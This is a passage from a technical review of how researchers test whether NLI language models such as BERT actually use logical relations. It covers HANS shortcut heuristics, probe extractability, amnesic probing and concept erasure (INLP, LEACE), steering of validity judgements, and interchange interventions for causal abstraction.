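When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six categories, but it had not necessarily learned a general rule. In further runs, they left some types of pair out of the added data. A model that had seen only entailed passives got almost none of the non-entailed ones right, and one that had seen only non-entailed passives failed on the entailed ones. Each seems to have learned a new shortcut of giving passives the label they had in training.

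Fine-tuned BERT models still have this weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary training on MultiNLI gave 9.5% accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for the broadest heuristic. A method that finds cues and reduces the model's reliance on them raised this to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Larger models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on all of HANS without task-specific training, compared with 52% for fine-tuned BERT.

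A model can score higher on HANS without getting better at recognizing entailment. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, which made GPT-4o reject entailment more often. This raises scores on HANS because the usual mistake there is to accept entailment where there is none.

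### One accuracy, many models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the classification head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But on HANS's non-entailed pairs for the broadest heuristic, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and on pairs with the subject and object swapped, from 0% to 66%.

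Every run labelled at least 93% of the corresponding entailed pairs correctly, so the better runs were not just less likely to answer "entailment". Some runs must have used word order more than others. But even the best run was right on only 4% of the non-entailed passives, so none used it reliably.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found that models that rely on overlap and models that generalise better lie in separate regions of weight space.

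Two models with the same accuracy can therefore reach their answers differently, even if they share an architecture, pretraining and training data. If a probe finds grammatical roles in one run and a HANS test shows that another run does not use them, the discrepancy may only reflect a difference between the runs. Researchers need to probe and test the same run, then repeat both on several others. The correlations between LogBERT's outputs could also differ between runs with the same F1.

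### Predicting which feature a model will use

BERT could encode grammatical roles and still rely on word overlap. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that whether a model relies on such a cue depends on how easy the right feature is to extract before fine-tuning, compared with the cue, and on how often the training data show the cue without the right feature.

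They measure ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), as Voita and Titov did for probes. Their measure of relative extractability is

MDL(cue) / MDL(target)

where the target is the feature that truly determines the label. If the cue costs 100 kilobits and the target 200, the ratio is 0.5, and the cue is easier to extract. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier.

Lovering and colleagues first trained small networks on sequences of ten numbers in which the cue was a 2. When the target was a 1, which is as easy to detect as the cue, the networks learned to ignore the cue even when only 0.1% of the training examples contained it without the target. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the networks still made errors after training on far more examples that contained the cue without the target.

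The researchers then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of target and cue. In one, the target was whether "ever" occurs in a downward monotone context, and the cue was a negating word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both. The ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the cue, because "not" does not apply to "ever resigned".

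For each combination, they found the smallest share of such cue-only examples at which the model classified test sentences almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99). This share tended to be smaller when the relative extractability of the target was higher, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was much easier to extract than the cue, models could learn it even from data in which the two always occurred together.

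This explanation fits the HANS results. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic make up less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. Adding HANS-like pairs raised the share to about 3.6%, and BERT stopped following the heuristic on those types of pair. But Lovering and colleagues did not test NLI, and their sentences came from simple templates with one cue at a time. They also note that they did not show that extractability is the cause. One could test this by making a feature easier to extract through extra training and checking whether the model then needs less evidence to use it.

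Lovering and colleagues calculated description length by training the whole model, whereas Voita and Titov had trained probes on frozen vectors. The measure used by Lovering and colleagues therefore reflects how easily a model learns a feature during fine-tuning, which is closer to the behaviour they wanted to predict than a normal probe result is. A probe on frozen vectors might predict the model's behaviour less well.

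*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the idea is hard to apply to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

### Building data that separate cue and relation

To find out whether a probe detects contradiction or just a negating word, researchers need pairs with every combination of the two. The sentences about the children can provide them:

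| | "Not" in the hypothesis | No "not" in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "holding plants" / "not holding plants" | "not holding plants" / "holding flowers" |
| No contradiction | "not holding plants" / "not holding flowers" | "holding flowers" / "holding plants" |

A probe that looks only for "not" in the hypothesis scores 50% when each cell has the same number of pairs. However, this table contains a new cue, because both contradictions, and no other pairs, have "not" in exactly one of the two sentences. The dataset also needs neutral pairs like "holding plants" / "not holding flowers", and contradictions without negation, such as "standing" / "sitting". Before using the data, researchers should train simple classifiers on the hypothesis alone, on word overlap and on mismatched negation, and check that none of them beats guessing. One check is not enough, since SICK passes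 the hypothesis-only test even though its neutral pairs share far fewer words than the others.

Ryb and van Schijndel (2021), in *Analytical, Symbolic and First-Order Reasoning within Neural Architectures*, built a dataset in which word overlap does not reliably indicate entailment. For the premise "Alice got home by 2PM and met Bob then", the hypothesis "Alice met Bob at 2PM" follows and repeats the premise's words. "Someone saw someone else in the afternoon" also follows but shares almost no words with the premise. Other hypotheses, such as "Alice met home by Bob", reuse the words but do not follow.

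A probe trained only on entailments with low word overlap between premise and hypothesis did not reliably recognise those with high overlap. Ryb and van Schijndel conclude that it had learned to associate entailment with a lack of overlap, and recommend training on both kinds. Low overlap still always means entailment in their dataset, because it has no low-overlap hypotheses that do not follow from the premise. They suggest adding contradictory hypotheses with low overlap.

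Training and testing on balanced data shows whether a probe can extract the relation without the cue. Training on ordinary data and testing on pairs where the cue points to the wrong label shows whether the probe relies on the cue or the relation. In both cases, it is best to report accuracy for each cell of the table. It is also best to hold out whole templates for testing, since the passives in HANS show how easily a model can learn a template's usual label.

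Niven and Kao's method of negating the claim would also work for LogBERT. "Culinary arts developed over centuries may be lost" attacks the claim that humans should stop eating animal meat, and supports the claim that they should not stop. Because the statement stays the same, its wording cannot explain a change in LogBERT's answer. Researchers could test whether the contradiction and attack outputs change together when the claim is negated. Examples like this one are especially useful because mismatched negation is also a misleading cue here. Neither sentence contains "not" when the statement attacks the claim, and only one does when the statement supports it.

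## Testing whether the model uses an encoded relation by removing it

Even a probe that passes every test on balanced data shows only that a model encodes a relation, not that the model uses it to choose an answer. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models on 69,652 MultiNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a model choose a label. Probes for past and present tense nevertheless worked about as well on these models as on models trained on an equally large ordinary sample of MultiNLI. For a model that adds up word vectors, the probes scored 82.2% and 82.4% on the two versions. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar, and across four types of model the gap was always under three points.

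Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the simplest model started with random vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. But training can add information that the task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on an artificial task where the label depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and the network still encoded whether a string contained it.

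These models predate transformers and the properties are grammatical, so the lesson applies to logical relations in BERT only by analogy. BERT carries over much more from pretraining than word vectors do, which makes leftover information more likely. But some NLI pairs require knowing that flowers are plants, whereas the past-tense pairs never required distinguishing tenses.

### Amnesic probing

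To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing it and observing what happens to the model's answers. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the model's vectors.
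2. Remove the part of each vector that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on the modified vectors and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the modified vectors through the rest of the model and measure its accuracy on its own task.

If the property has two values, the probe has a single weight vector. With w as this vector scaled to length 1, the second step is

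h′ = h − (w·h)w

The result has no component along w, so this probe can no longer tell any two inputs apart. Other directions may still carry the property, which is why the procedure repeats. After n rounds, the combined operation is multiplication by the matrix

P = I − (R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where I leaves a vector unchanged and Rᵢ extracts the part that the i-th probe used.

Removing almost anything from a vector can harm a model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they added the correct property labels to the modified vectors and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

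One study tested how well BERT predicts words from its last layer. With the words visible in the input, BERT got 94.1% right. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though a probe could detect phrase beginnings with 85.1% accuracy. When BERT had to predict masked words, as in its pretraining, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after removing random directions.

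Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not mean a property matters for the task. Across their six properties, the rank correlation between probe score and importance to the task was only about 0.09, though with six data points only a very strong correlation would have been detectable. The comparison is also uneven because each round of INLP removes about as many directions as the property has labels. Removing part-of-speech information took out 264 directions, while removing information about phrase beginnings took out only 36.

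Accuracy can also drop when the model never used the relation that was removed. Suppose a vector contains one number for contradiction and one for negation, and the classification head uses only the first. Because negation often accompanies contradiction in NLI data, a probe for negation may give weight to both numbers, such as w = (0.6, 0.8). For a contradiction with the vector (1, 2), the probe's score is 2.2, and the projection changes the vector to (−0.32, 0.24). The head no longer detects the contradiction because the first number has fallen from 1 to −0.32.

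In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this can happen even if the negation number alone is enough for a perfect probe. Using the contradiction number as well can separate the two groups by a wider margin, and such probes are trained to favor wider margins. In experiments on MultiNLI and three other datasets, INLP removed more of the information the task needed as the correlation between property and label grew, until the model's accuracy fell to chance.

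### Erasing a property with less damage

*LEACE*, the paper on concept erasure mentioned earlier, offers a way to avoid the many rounds of INLP. By its theorem about class means, it is enough to make these means equal, and *LEACE* derives the smallest change that does so:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

μ is the mean of the vectors. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, Q extracts the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that removing one direction is enough for a property with two values.

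The guarantee covers only linear probes. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. The guarantee also applies to cross-entropy, not accuracy. Suppose each vector is a single number. It is +1 for 90% of entailed pairs and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of other pairs and +9 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a newly trained linear probe would learn nothing, but a head that answers "entailment" whenever the number is positive would be right 90% of the time.

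Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer compared three erasure methods on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between the class mean and the mean of the other classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had proposed it as a replacement for repeated projections. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent after each removal and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Unmodified BERT scored 94.12%.

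| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues infer that INLP cannot establish a causal link in these cases, but the random control was also unfair. For dependencies, it removed 779 random directions, enough to erase a BERT vector of 768 numbers completely. Directions found by probes overlap more, so in the version with masked words, removing INLP's 738 directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425.

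Both newer methods clearly harmed BERT more than their random controls did, so BERT seems to depend on these properties. The size of the effect is less certain. INLP probably exaggerates it by damaging other information, while LEACE may understate it because information can remain in nonlinear form.

Later layers can also recompute a property that researchers have removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. *LEACE* therefore introduces "concept scrubbing", which erases the property at every layer in turn. For LLaMA-7B, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the choice of method can greatly change how important a property appears,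 even with a random control. The paper did not test concepts narrower than parts of speech, and most logical relations are narrower.

### Removing the ingredients of entailment

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied amnesic probing to the logical relations themselves. Like the pair about the children, each of its sentence pairs replaces a noun phrase with a narrower, broader or unrelated one in an upward or downward monotone context. The correct label depends only on the relation between the two noun phrases and the monotonicity of the context.

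They tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on NLI, some of them also trained on HELP, a monotonicity dataset. They removed information about the word relation, monotonicity, or the combination of the two from the last-layer [CLS] vector. As a sanity check, they also removed information about the correct entailment label, which should reduce a model to guessing because NLI requires information about entailment. The table gives each model's accuracy on the pairs and the change in percentage points after each removal.

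| Model | Before | Word relation | Monotonicity | Both | Entailment label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 80% | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| RoBERTa, "double finetuning" | 80% | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 57% | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 46% | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 49% | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

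Judging by the probes, most of the removals worked. In the first model, for example, probe accuracy fell from 80.6% to 40.2% for the word relation and from 87.7% to 41.4% for monotonicity. Yet the model's own accuracy hardly changed. By the usual reasoning of amnesic probing, this would mean that the model uses neither of the two facts that determine the answer. Rozanova and colleagues consider this a failure of the method, because removing the entailment label also had little effect.

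A simpler explanation for the single-ingredient results is that the model may already have combined the word relation with monotonicity into an answer by the last layer. That answer can have its own direction in the vector, as in the earlier example with +1 and −1, so removing one ingredient may barely change it. The classification head needs only the finished answer, so the experiment cannot show whether earlier layers used the ingredients. A better test would be to erase the ingredients from earlier layers and run the rest of the model.

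This explanation does not cover removing both ingredients together. The combination of the two determines the label, so erasing all linear information about that combination should erase the label too.

The sanity check is less conclusive than it looks, because accuracy could not have dropped much in three of the models. In the two BERT models, probes for the label scored only 47.1% and 42.4% before the removal, and about the same after it. RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI started at 57% accuracy, roughly what a probe still achieved after the label had supposedly been erased. A large drop was possible only in the other two models. Accuracy fell by 16.5 points in one and by 1.6 points in the other, which was trained on MultiNLI and HELP.

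After the removal, a probe identified the label in this last model with 40.6% accuracy, but the classification head was still right about 78% of the time. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too little. The vectors have hundreds of dimensions and the properties only a few labels, so INLP removes few directions, and the label may be encoded redundantly in the rest. In their control experiments, keeping as few as three randomly chosen directions sometimes preserved the model's full accuracy. Removing a few random directions never lowered accuracy, so it was not a useful baseline.

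Redundancy alone does not explain why the probes failed, since INLP continues until they find nothing more. If the head is linear, as Rozanova and colleagues assume when they set nonlinear information aside, then its 78% accuracy means that a linear classifier could still detect the label, and the probes must have missed something, as in the example with equal means. Alternatively, the head may have used nonlinear information, since RoBERTa's standard classification head has a hidden layer. In both cases, chance-level probe accuracy did not mean that the head could no longer detect the label.

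Rozanova and colleagues then reversed the procedure. Their "mnestic" probing keeps only the directions that the probes found and discards everything else:

h′ = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)h

They added these directions round by round and measured how the model's accuracy recovered. It rose steeply for the entailment label and the combined ingredients, and almost as steeply for the word relation. For monotonicity, it rose only slightly faster than when they added directions chosen without a probe.

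This could mean that the models use the word relation more than monotonicity, as Geiger and colleagues' results suggest. But the word relation also predicts the label better on its own, because an unrelated word never produces entailment in these pairs. Monotonicity alone predicts little or nothing if narrower and broader words are equally common. Probes for the word relation may therefore have found directions that encode the label, and keeping these would restore accuracy even if the head didn't use the relation itself.

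### Pushing a model towards "valid"

Erasure removes a relation but cannot replace it with its opposite. Researchers who study generative models often attempt the replacement with steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for standardised vectors, using steering to delete a concept is a special case of the erasure method LEACE.

Recent studies have tried to steer judgements of logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist. People often confuse validity with plausibility, and Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same bias in language models. They found a strong effect for syllogisms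 like this one, but detected no significant effect on accuracy in a simple NLI task, where one item was to infer from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used 1,280 syllogisms to look for the source of this bias in ten models. Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 60.9% of the valid ones with false conclusions. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.0% when the conclusion was false and 67.5% when it was true. The average of the two gaps, the "content effect", was 0.348, and it fell to 0.096 when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

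The validity vector was the model's average hidden state just before it answered "valid" minus the average just before it answered "invalid". The plausibility vector was computed in the same way, from a task in which the model judged single statements as true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting the validity vector reversed nearly every validity judgement. The plausibility vector could also reverse validity judgements, and the validity vector could reverse plausibility judgements.

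The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to those for two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one word is broader than another. Models with more similar validity and plausibility directions tended to show larger content effects (p = 0.017). But having models write out their reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so the similarity cannot fully explain the effect.

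The validity vector may encode "about to say valid" rather than the outcome of a logical analysis, because Bertolazzi and colleagues built the vectors from the model's answers, not the correct labels, and measured them just before the answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports this concern. It found that steering works mainly in late layers, where a direction lines up with the words the model is about to produce, and that steering concepts present in earlier layers may have no effect. Since "valid" and "true" have related meanings, a push towards one word might also favour the other. Researchers could test this by having the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meaning changes from prompt to prompt.

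*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a different vector, the difference between hidden states that led to correct answers and those that led to errors caused by plausibility. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with this vector raised accuracy on syllogisms from 78.3% to 85.1% and more than halved the content effect. However, subtracting the vector worked best for Llama 3.2 1B, and for two other models no setting helped when the prompt contained no examples. Adding a vector that represented correct reasoning should help, but this one mainly raised accuracy on either valid or invalid arguments while lowering it on the other, as a vector for a general tendency to answer "valid" would.

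Valentino and colleagues therefore developed a method that chooses whether to add or subtract the vector for each argument. It finds the labelled arguments with the most similar hidden states and chooses according to whether most of them are valid. This improved accuracy by up to 15 points on models that had not responded to ordinary steering, which suggests that these models encode validity more reliably than they use it. It does not show that they reason better after steering, because part of the judgement now comes from the comparison with labelled arguments.

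### What a change in accuracy proves

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that imperfect erasure, which leaves some information behind or affects other concepts, undermines causal claims. Researchers should therefore check that their erasure method can change a model's accuracy before taking unchanged accuracy as evidence that the model does not use a relation. If erasing the entailment label does not reduce the model to guessing, unchanged accuracy after erasing the word relation is weak evidence. Erasure may also produce vectors unlike any that the model computes from real text. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by taking the replacement vector from another input.

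Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of removing a relation. Geiger and colleagues' SNLI model got nearly all pairs without "not" right and nearly all pairs with it wrong, scoring about 53% overall. If the model relied on the word relation and ignored negation, erasing the relation should bring its accuracy close to 50% in both groups. Overall accuracy would then fall by only about three points, even though the model had lost the information it used for nearly all its answers. Something similar may explain why removing the word relation from the MultiNLI RoBERTa raised its accuracy by nine points. Researchers should report accuracy for each group separately and count how many answers change.

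A specific prediction like this is also less likely to come true by accident than a prediction of a general drop. For LogBERT, one could erase entailment from the [CLS] vector, then compare statements that entail the claim with statements that support it without entailing it, as news of record revenue supports a prediction about Walmart's stock price. If LogBERT uses entailment, its support probability should fall mainly for the statements that entail the claim.

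Because entailment and support are correlated in ordinary arguments, the erasure could easily damage the information about support. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant of LEACE, called SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. But if LogBERT bases its support judgements on entailment, SPLINCE might preserve the information that the test is meant to remove. It would be safer to calculate the erasure from arguments chosen so that entailment and support are uncorrelated. If the support probability still fell equally for both kinds of statement, unintended damage from the erasure would be the more likely explanation.

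## Swapping internal states to test for a rule

Erasing a relation can show that a model depends on it. Interchange interventions test a more specific claim, that changing only the relation would change the answer in the way a rule predicts. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a vector from the second run into the first, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model follows the rule, its answer should match the one the rule gives when the rule's intermediate result changes in the same way.

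*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits. One program for this task computes x + y first and then adds z. Suppose a researcher guesses that the network stores x + y at a certain location. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and copy the vector at that location from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location holds only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the location doesn't affect the sum, the output should still be 6.

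When the network matches the program for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. The program leaves out most of what the neurons do but correctly predicts the effect of intervening on them.

### Negation and word relations in BERT

Geiger and colleagues had already used such swaps on pairs like the one about the children and the flowers. Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 of these pairs. They took sentences from SNLI, looked up broader and narrower nouns in the lexical database WordNet, and kept a replacement only if the new word occurred in SNLI's training data and the sentence sounded natural. Each replacement gives two pairs, one in each direction. The short program for these pairs has one intermediate variable, the word relation, which the program reverses under "not".

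Looking for this program makes little sense in a model that gives wrong answers. After training on SNLI, BERT gave wrong answers for nearly all pairs with "not". SNLI has just 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained their models further on some of the MoNLI pairs with "not" and tested them on pairs with other words. The table gives accuracies in per cent before and after this training. CBOW adds up word vectors, while BiLSTM and ESIM are recurrent networks.

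| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Pairs with "not" before | Pairs with "not" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

A pretrained BERT model that was not trained on SNLI reached 96.7%, but one with neither pretraining nor SNLI training reached only 62.3%, so the knowledge of how words relate seems to come from pretraining.

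These scores are weaker evidence for the rule than they look. Every pair in the extra training and in the test contains "not", so a model could succeed by always reversing the word relation. Geiger and colleagues report no scores on pairs without "not" after the extra training. BERT's SNLI accuracy hardly changed, which is some evidence that it did not always reverse the relation. The held-out pairs are also built around only six words, and "dog" and "building" account for 152 of the 200.

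Geiger and colleagues studied 36 vectors in BERT, taken from [CLS] and the two changed words in each of the 12 layers. Linear probes recovered the word relation with high accuracy and selectivity from all of them except [CLS] in the first two layers, so the probes did little to narrow down where BERT stores the relation. Swapping between all pairs of examples takes about 7 million runs per location, too many to repeat at all 36. They therefore tried a random sample of swaps at every location, then ran all 7 million at the most promising one, the layer-3 vector at the changed word in the hypothesis.

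In one of their examples, the first pair contains "not" and changes "trees" to "elms". Its label is entailment, as in the example with plants and flowers. The second pair changes "pugs" to "dogs", so its hypothesis has the broader word. The researcher replaces the vector at "elms" with the one at "dogs". In the program, the same swap changes the word relation from "narrower" to "broader" and leaves "not" unchanged, so the answer becomes neutral. If BERT stores the relation in this vector and uses it as the program does, its answer should also become neutral.

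This swap alone would be weak evidence, because the later layers might simply be comparing "trees" with "dogs". Not holding trees doesn't entail not holding dogs, so the answer would be neutral either way. The opposite swap gives stronger evidence. If the pair about pugs also contains "not", its label is neutral. The vector at "elms" should change the answer to entailment, whereas a comparison of "pugs" with "elms" would leave it neutral. Geiger and colleagues counted two examples as matching only if the swaps worked in both directions.

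A simpler strategy could also pass the swap test. BERT might ignore the word in the premise and base its answer only on whether the hypothesis has a general word like "dogs" or a specific one like "elms". Its states would then behave like the program's variable without encoding any relation between two words. Testing words that are the broader term in some pairs and the narrower term in others would expose this strategy. For example, "dogs" is broader than "pugs" but narrower than "animals", so the program treats the vector at "dogs" differently depending on which pair it came from.

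### What "partially embeds" means

BERT did not match the program on all of MoNLI, so Geiger and colleagues looked for subsets within which every swap matched. They treated each example as a point, connected two points if the swaps between them matched in both directions, and searched for groups in which every point was connected to every other. Finding the largest such group is computationally infeasible for a graph this large, so they used a greedy search, which removes the worst-connected examples one at a time until all those left are connected to each other. It found four separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together about 9% of the data. They conclude from this that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation".

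The groups are not a coincidence. If each swap had a random effect on the answer, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This calculation treats the examples as independent, but swaps probably affect sentences with the same word in similar ways, and the largest group covers only 13 of MoNLI's 69 narrower words. If we instead count each word as a single unit and give each pair of words a 50% chance of matching, the expected number of matching groups of 13 words is still only about 10⁻¹⁰.

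It is less clear what the groups are evidence of, because the search selected examples by the outcome of their swaps, which guaranteed a perfect match within each group. Nothing identified in advance which examples would belong to a group, so the result does not yet predict how BERT will treat a new sentence. Geiger and colleagues note that the 13 words form a coherent semantic area, so an obvious follow-up is to write new sentences with those words and test whether the swaps still match. Matches would support a rule with a limited range, while mismatches would suggest that the search had picked out examples that happened to fit together.

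However, the size of the groups may understate how often BERT follows the program, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. If each swap had an independent 90% chance of matching, the largest group in MoNLI would probably have fewer than 50 examples. BERT may also store the relation at different locations for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, as Geiger and colleagues point out.

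### Measuring how often the swaps match

Later studies mostly report the share of all swaps that match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define this interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [P(b, s) = N(b, s)]

where n is the number of inputs, b is the input that receives the swap and s is the one that supplies the state. P(b, s) is the program's answer to b with its intermediate variable taken from s, and N(b, s) is the network's answer to b with the corresponding vector taken from s. The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

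A small network from the same paper shows how IIA differs from ordinary accuracy. It has two inputs, p and q, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. All four possible inputs get the right answer. The program stores p in one variable and q in another, and the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ play these roles. Now take the input (0, 1) and replace its h₁ with the one from (1, 0). In the program, both variables are now 1 and the answer is "true". In the network, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the answer is "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

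IIA needs a baseline. Suppose a model labels all of MoNLI correctly and a researcher swaps a vector that has no effect on its answers. The program's answer changes only when the two examples have different word relations, which is true of half the pairs. In the other half, the model's unchanged answer matches the program's, so the IIA is 50%. It is therefore best to report IIA separately for the swaps that should change the answer.

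### Rules with several steps

The MoNLI program has one intermediate step. For a harder test, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* used Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), a dataset of template sentences that combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". The program that labels the data works up a tree, first comparing the nouns and the adjectives and combining the results into a relation between the noun phrases. It then adds the verbs, negations and quantifiers to compute the relation between the sentences.

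The training set contains only as many examples as a simple symbolic learner would need to solve the test. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the test and a BiLSTM reached 46.3%, although both had learned the training examples almost perfectly. Even a network built to follow the tree had reached only 80.2%.

The researchers tested each intermediate relation separately to find out whether BERT works through the same steps as the program. They sampled 1,000 correctly labelled examples and made all 1 million possible swaps at each candidate location. For almost every step in the tree, they found a sizeable group of examples on which BERT matched the program, while the groups for the BiLSTM were much smaller. Probes for the relation between the two object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", succeeded at nearly every location, but the swaps worked at only a few, and best in layer 4 at the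 adjective position of the premise's object.

This is good evidence that swaps distinguish between locations better than probes do. The evidence that BERT follows the whole program is weaker. Each test used a simplified program with one intermediate variable, so the results don't show that BERT feeds the relation between the noun phrases into the next step, as the tree requires. Each step could also match BERT on a different group of examples. And a group qualified if at least one of its swaps should have changed the answer, so most of the swaps in a large group might be ones that should have no effect.

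### Training a network to match a program

Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned the test into a training method, interchange intervention training. During training, the network undergoes swaps and receives the program's answer as the correct label:

loss = Σ_b Σ_s cross-entropy(P(b, s), N(b, s))

The updates change the weights involved in both runs, since both runs contribute to the answer. If the loss falls to zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network by construction. For the small network with p and q, a single update raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

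For MQNLI, they trained BERT to store the relation between the two verb phrases at the verb of the premise. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". When they used layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA came close to 100%. Earlier layers worked less well, perhaps because too few layers came before them to compare the phrases.

They also trained BERT without swaps, on extra examples made by moving verb phrases from one sentence pair to another. This model also labelled every test example correctly, but its IIA was very low. Two models can therefore give the same correct answers when only one has the expected state at the location tested. The other model may still encode the relation elsewhere, since nothing in its training encouraged it to use that location, and a search of its other vectors might have found it.

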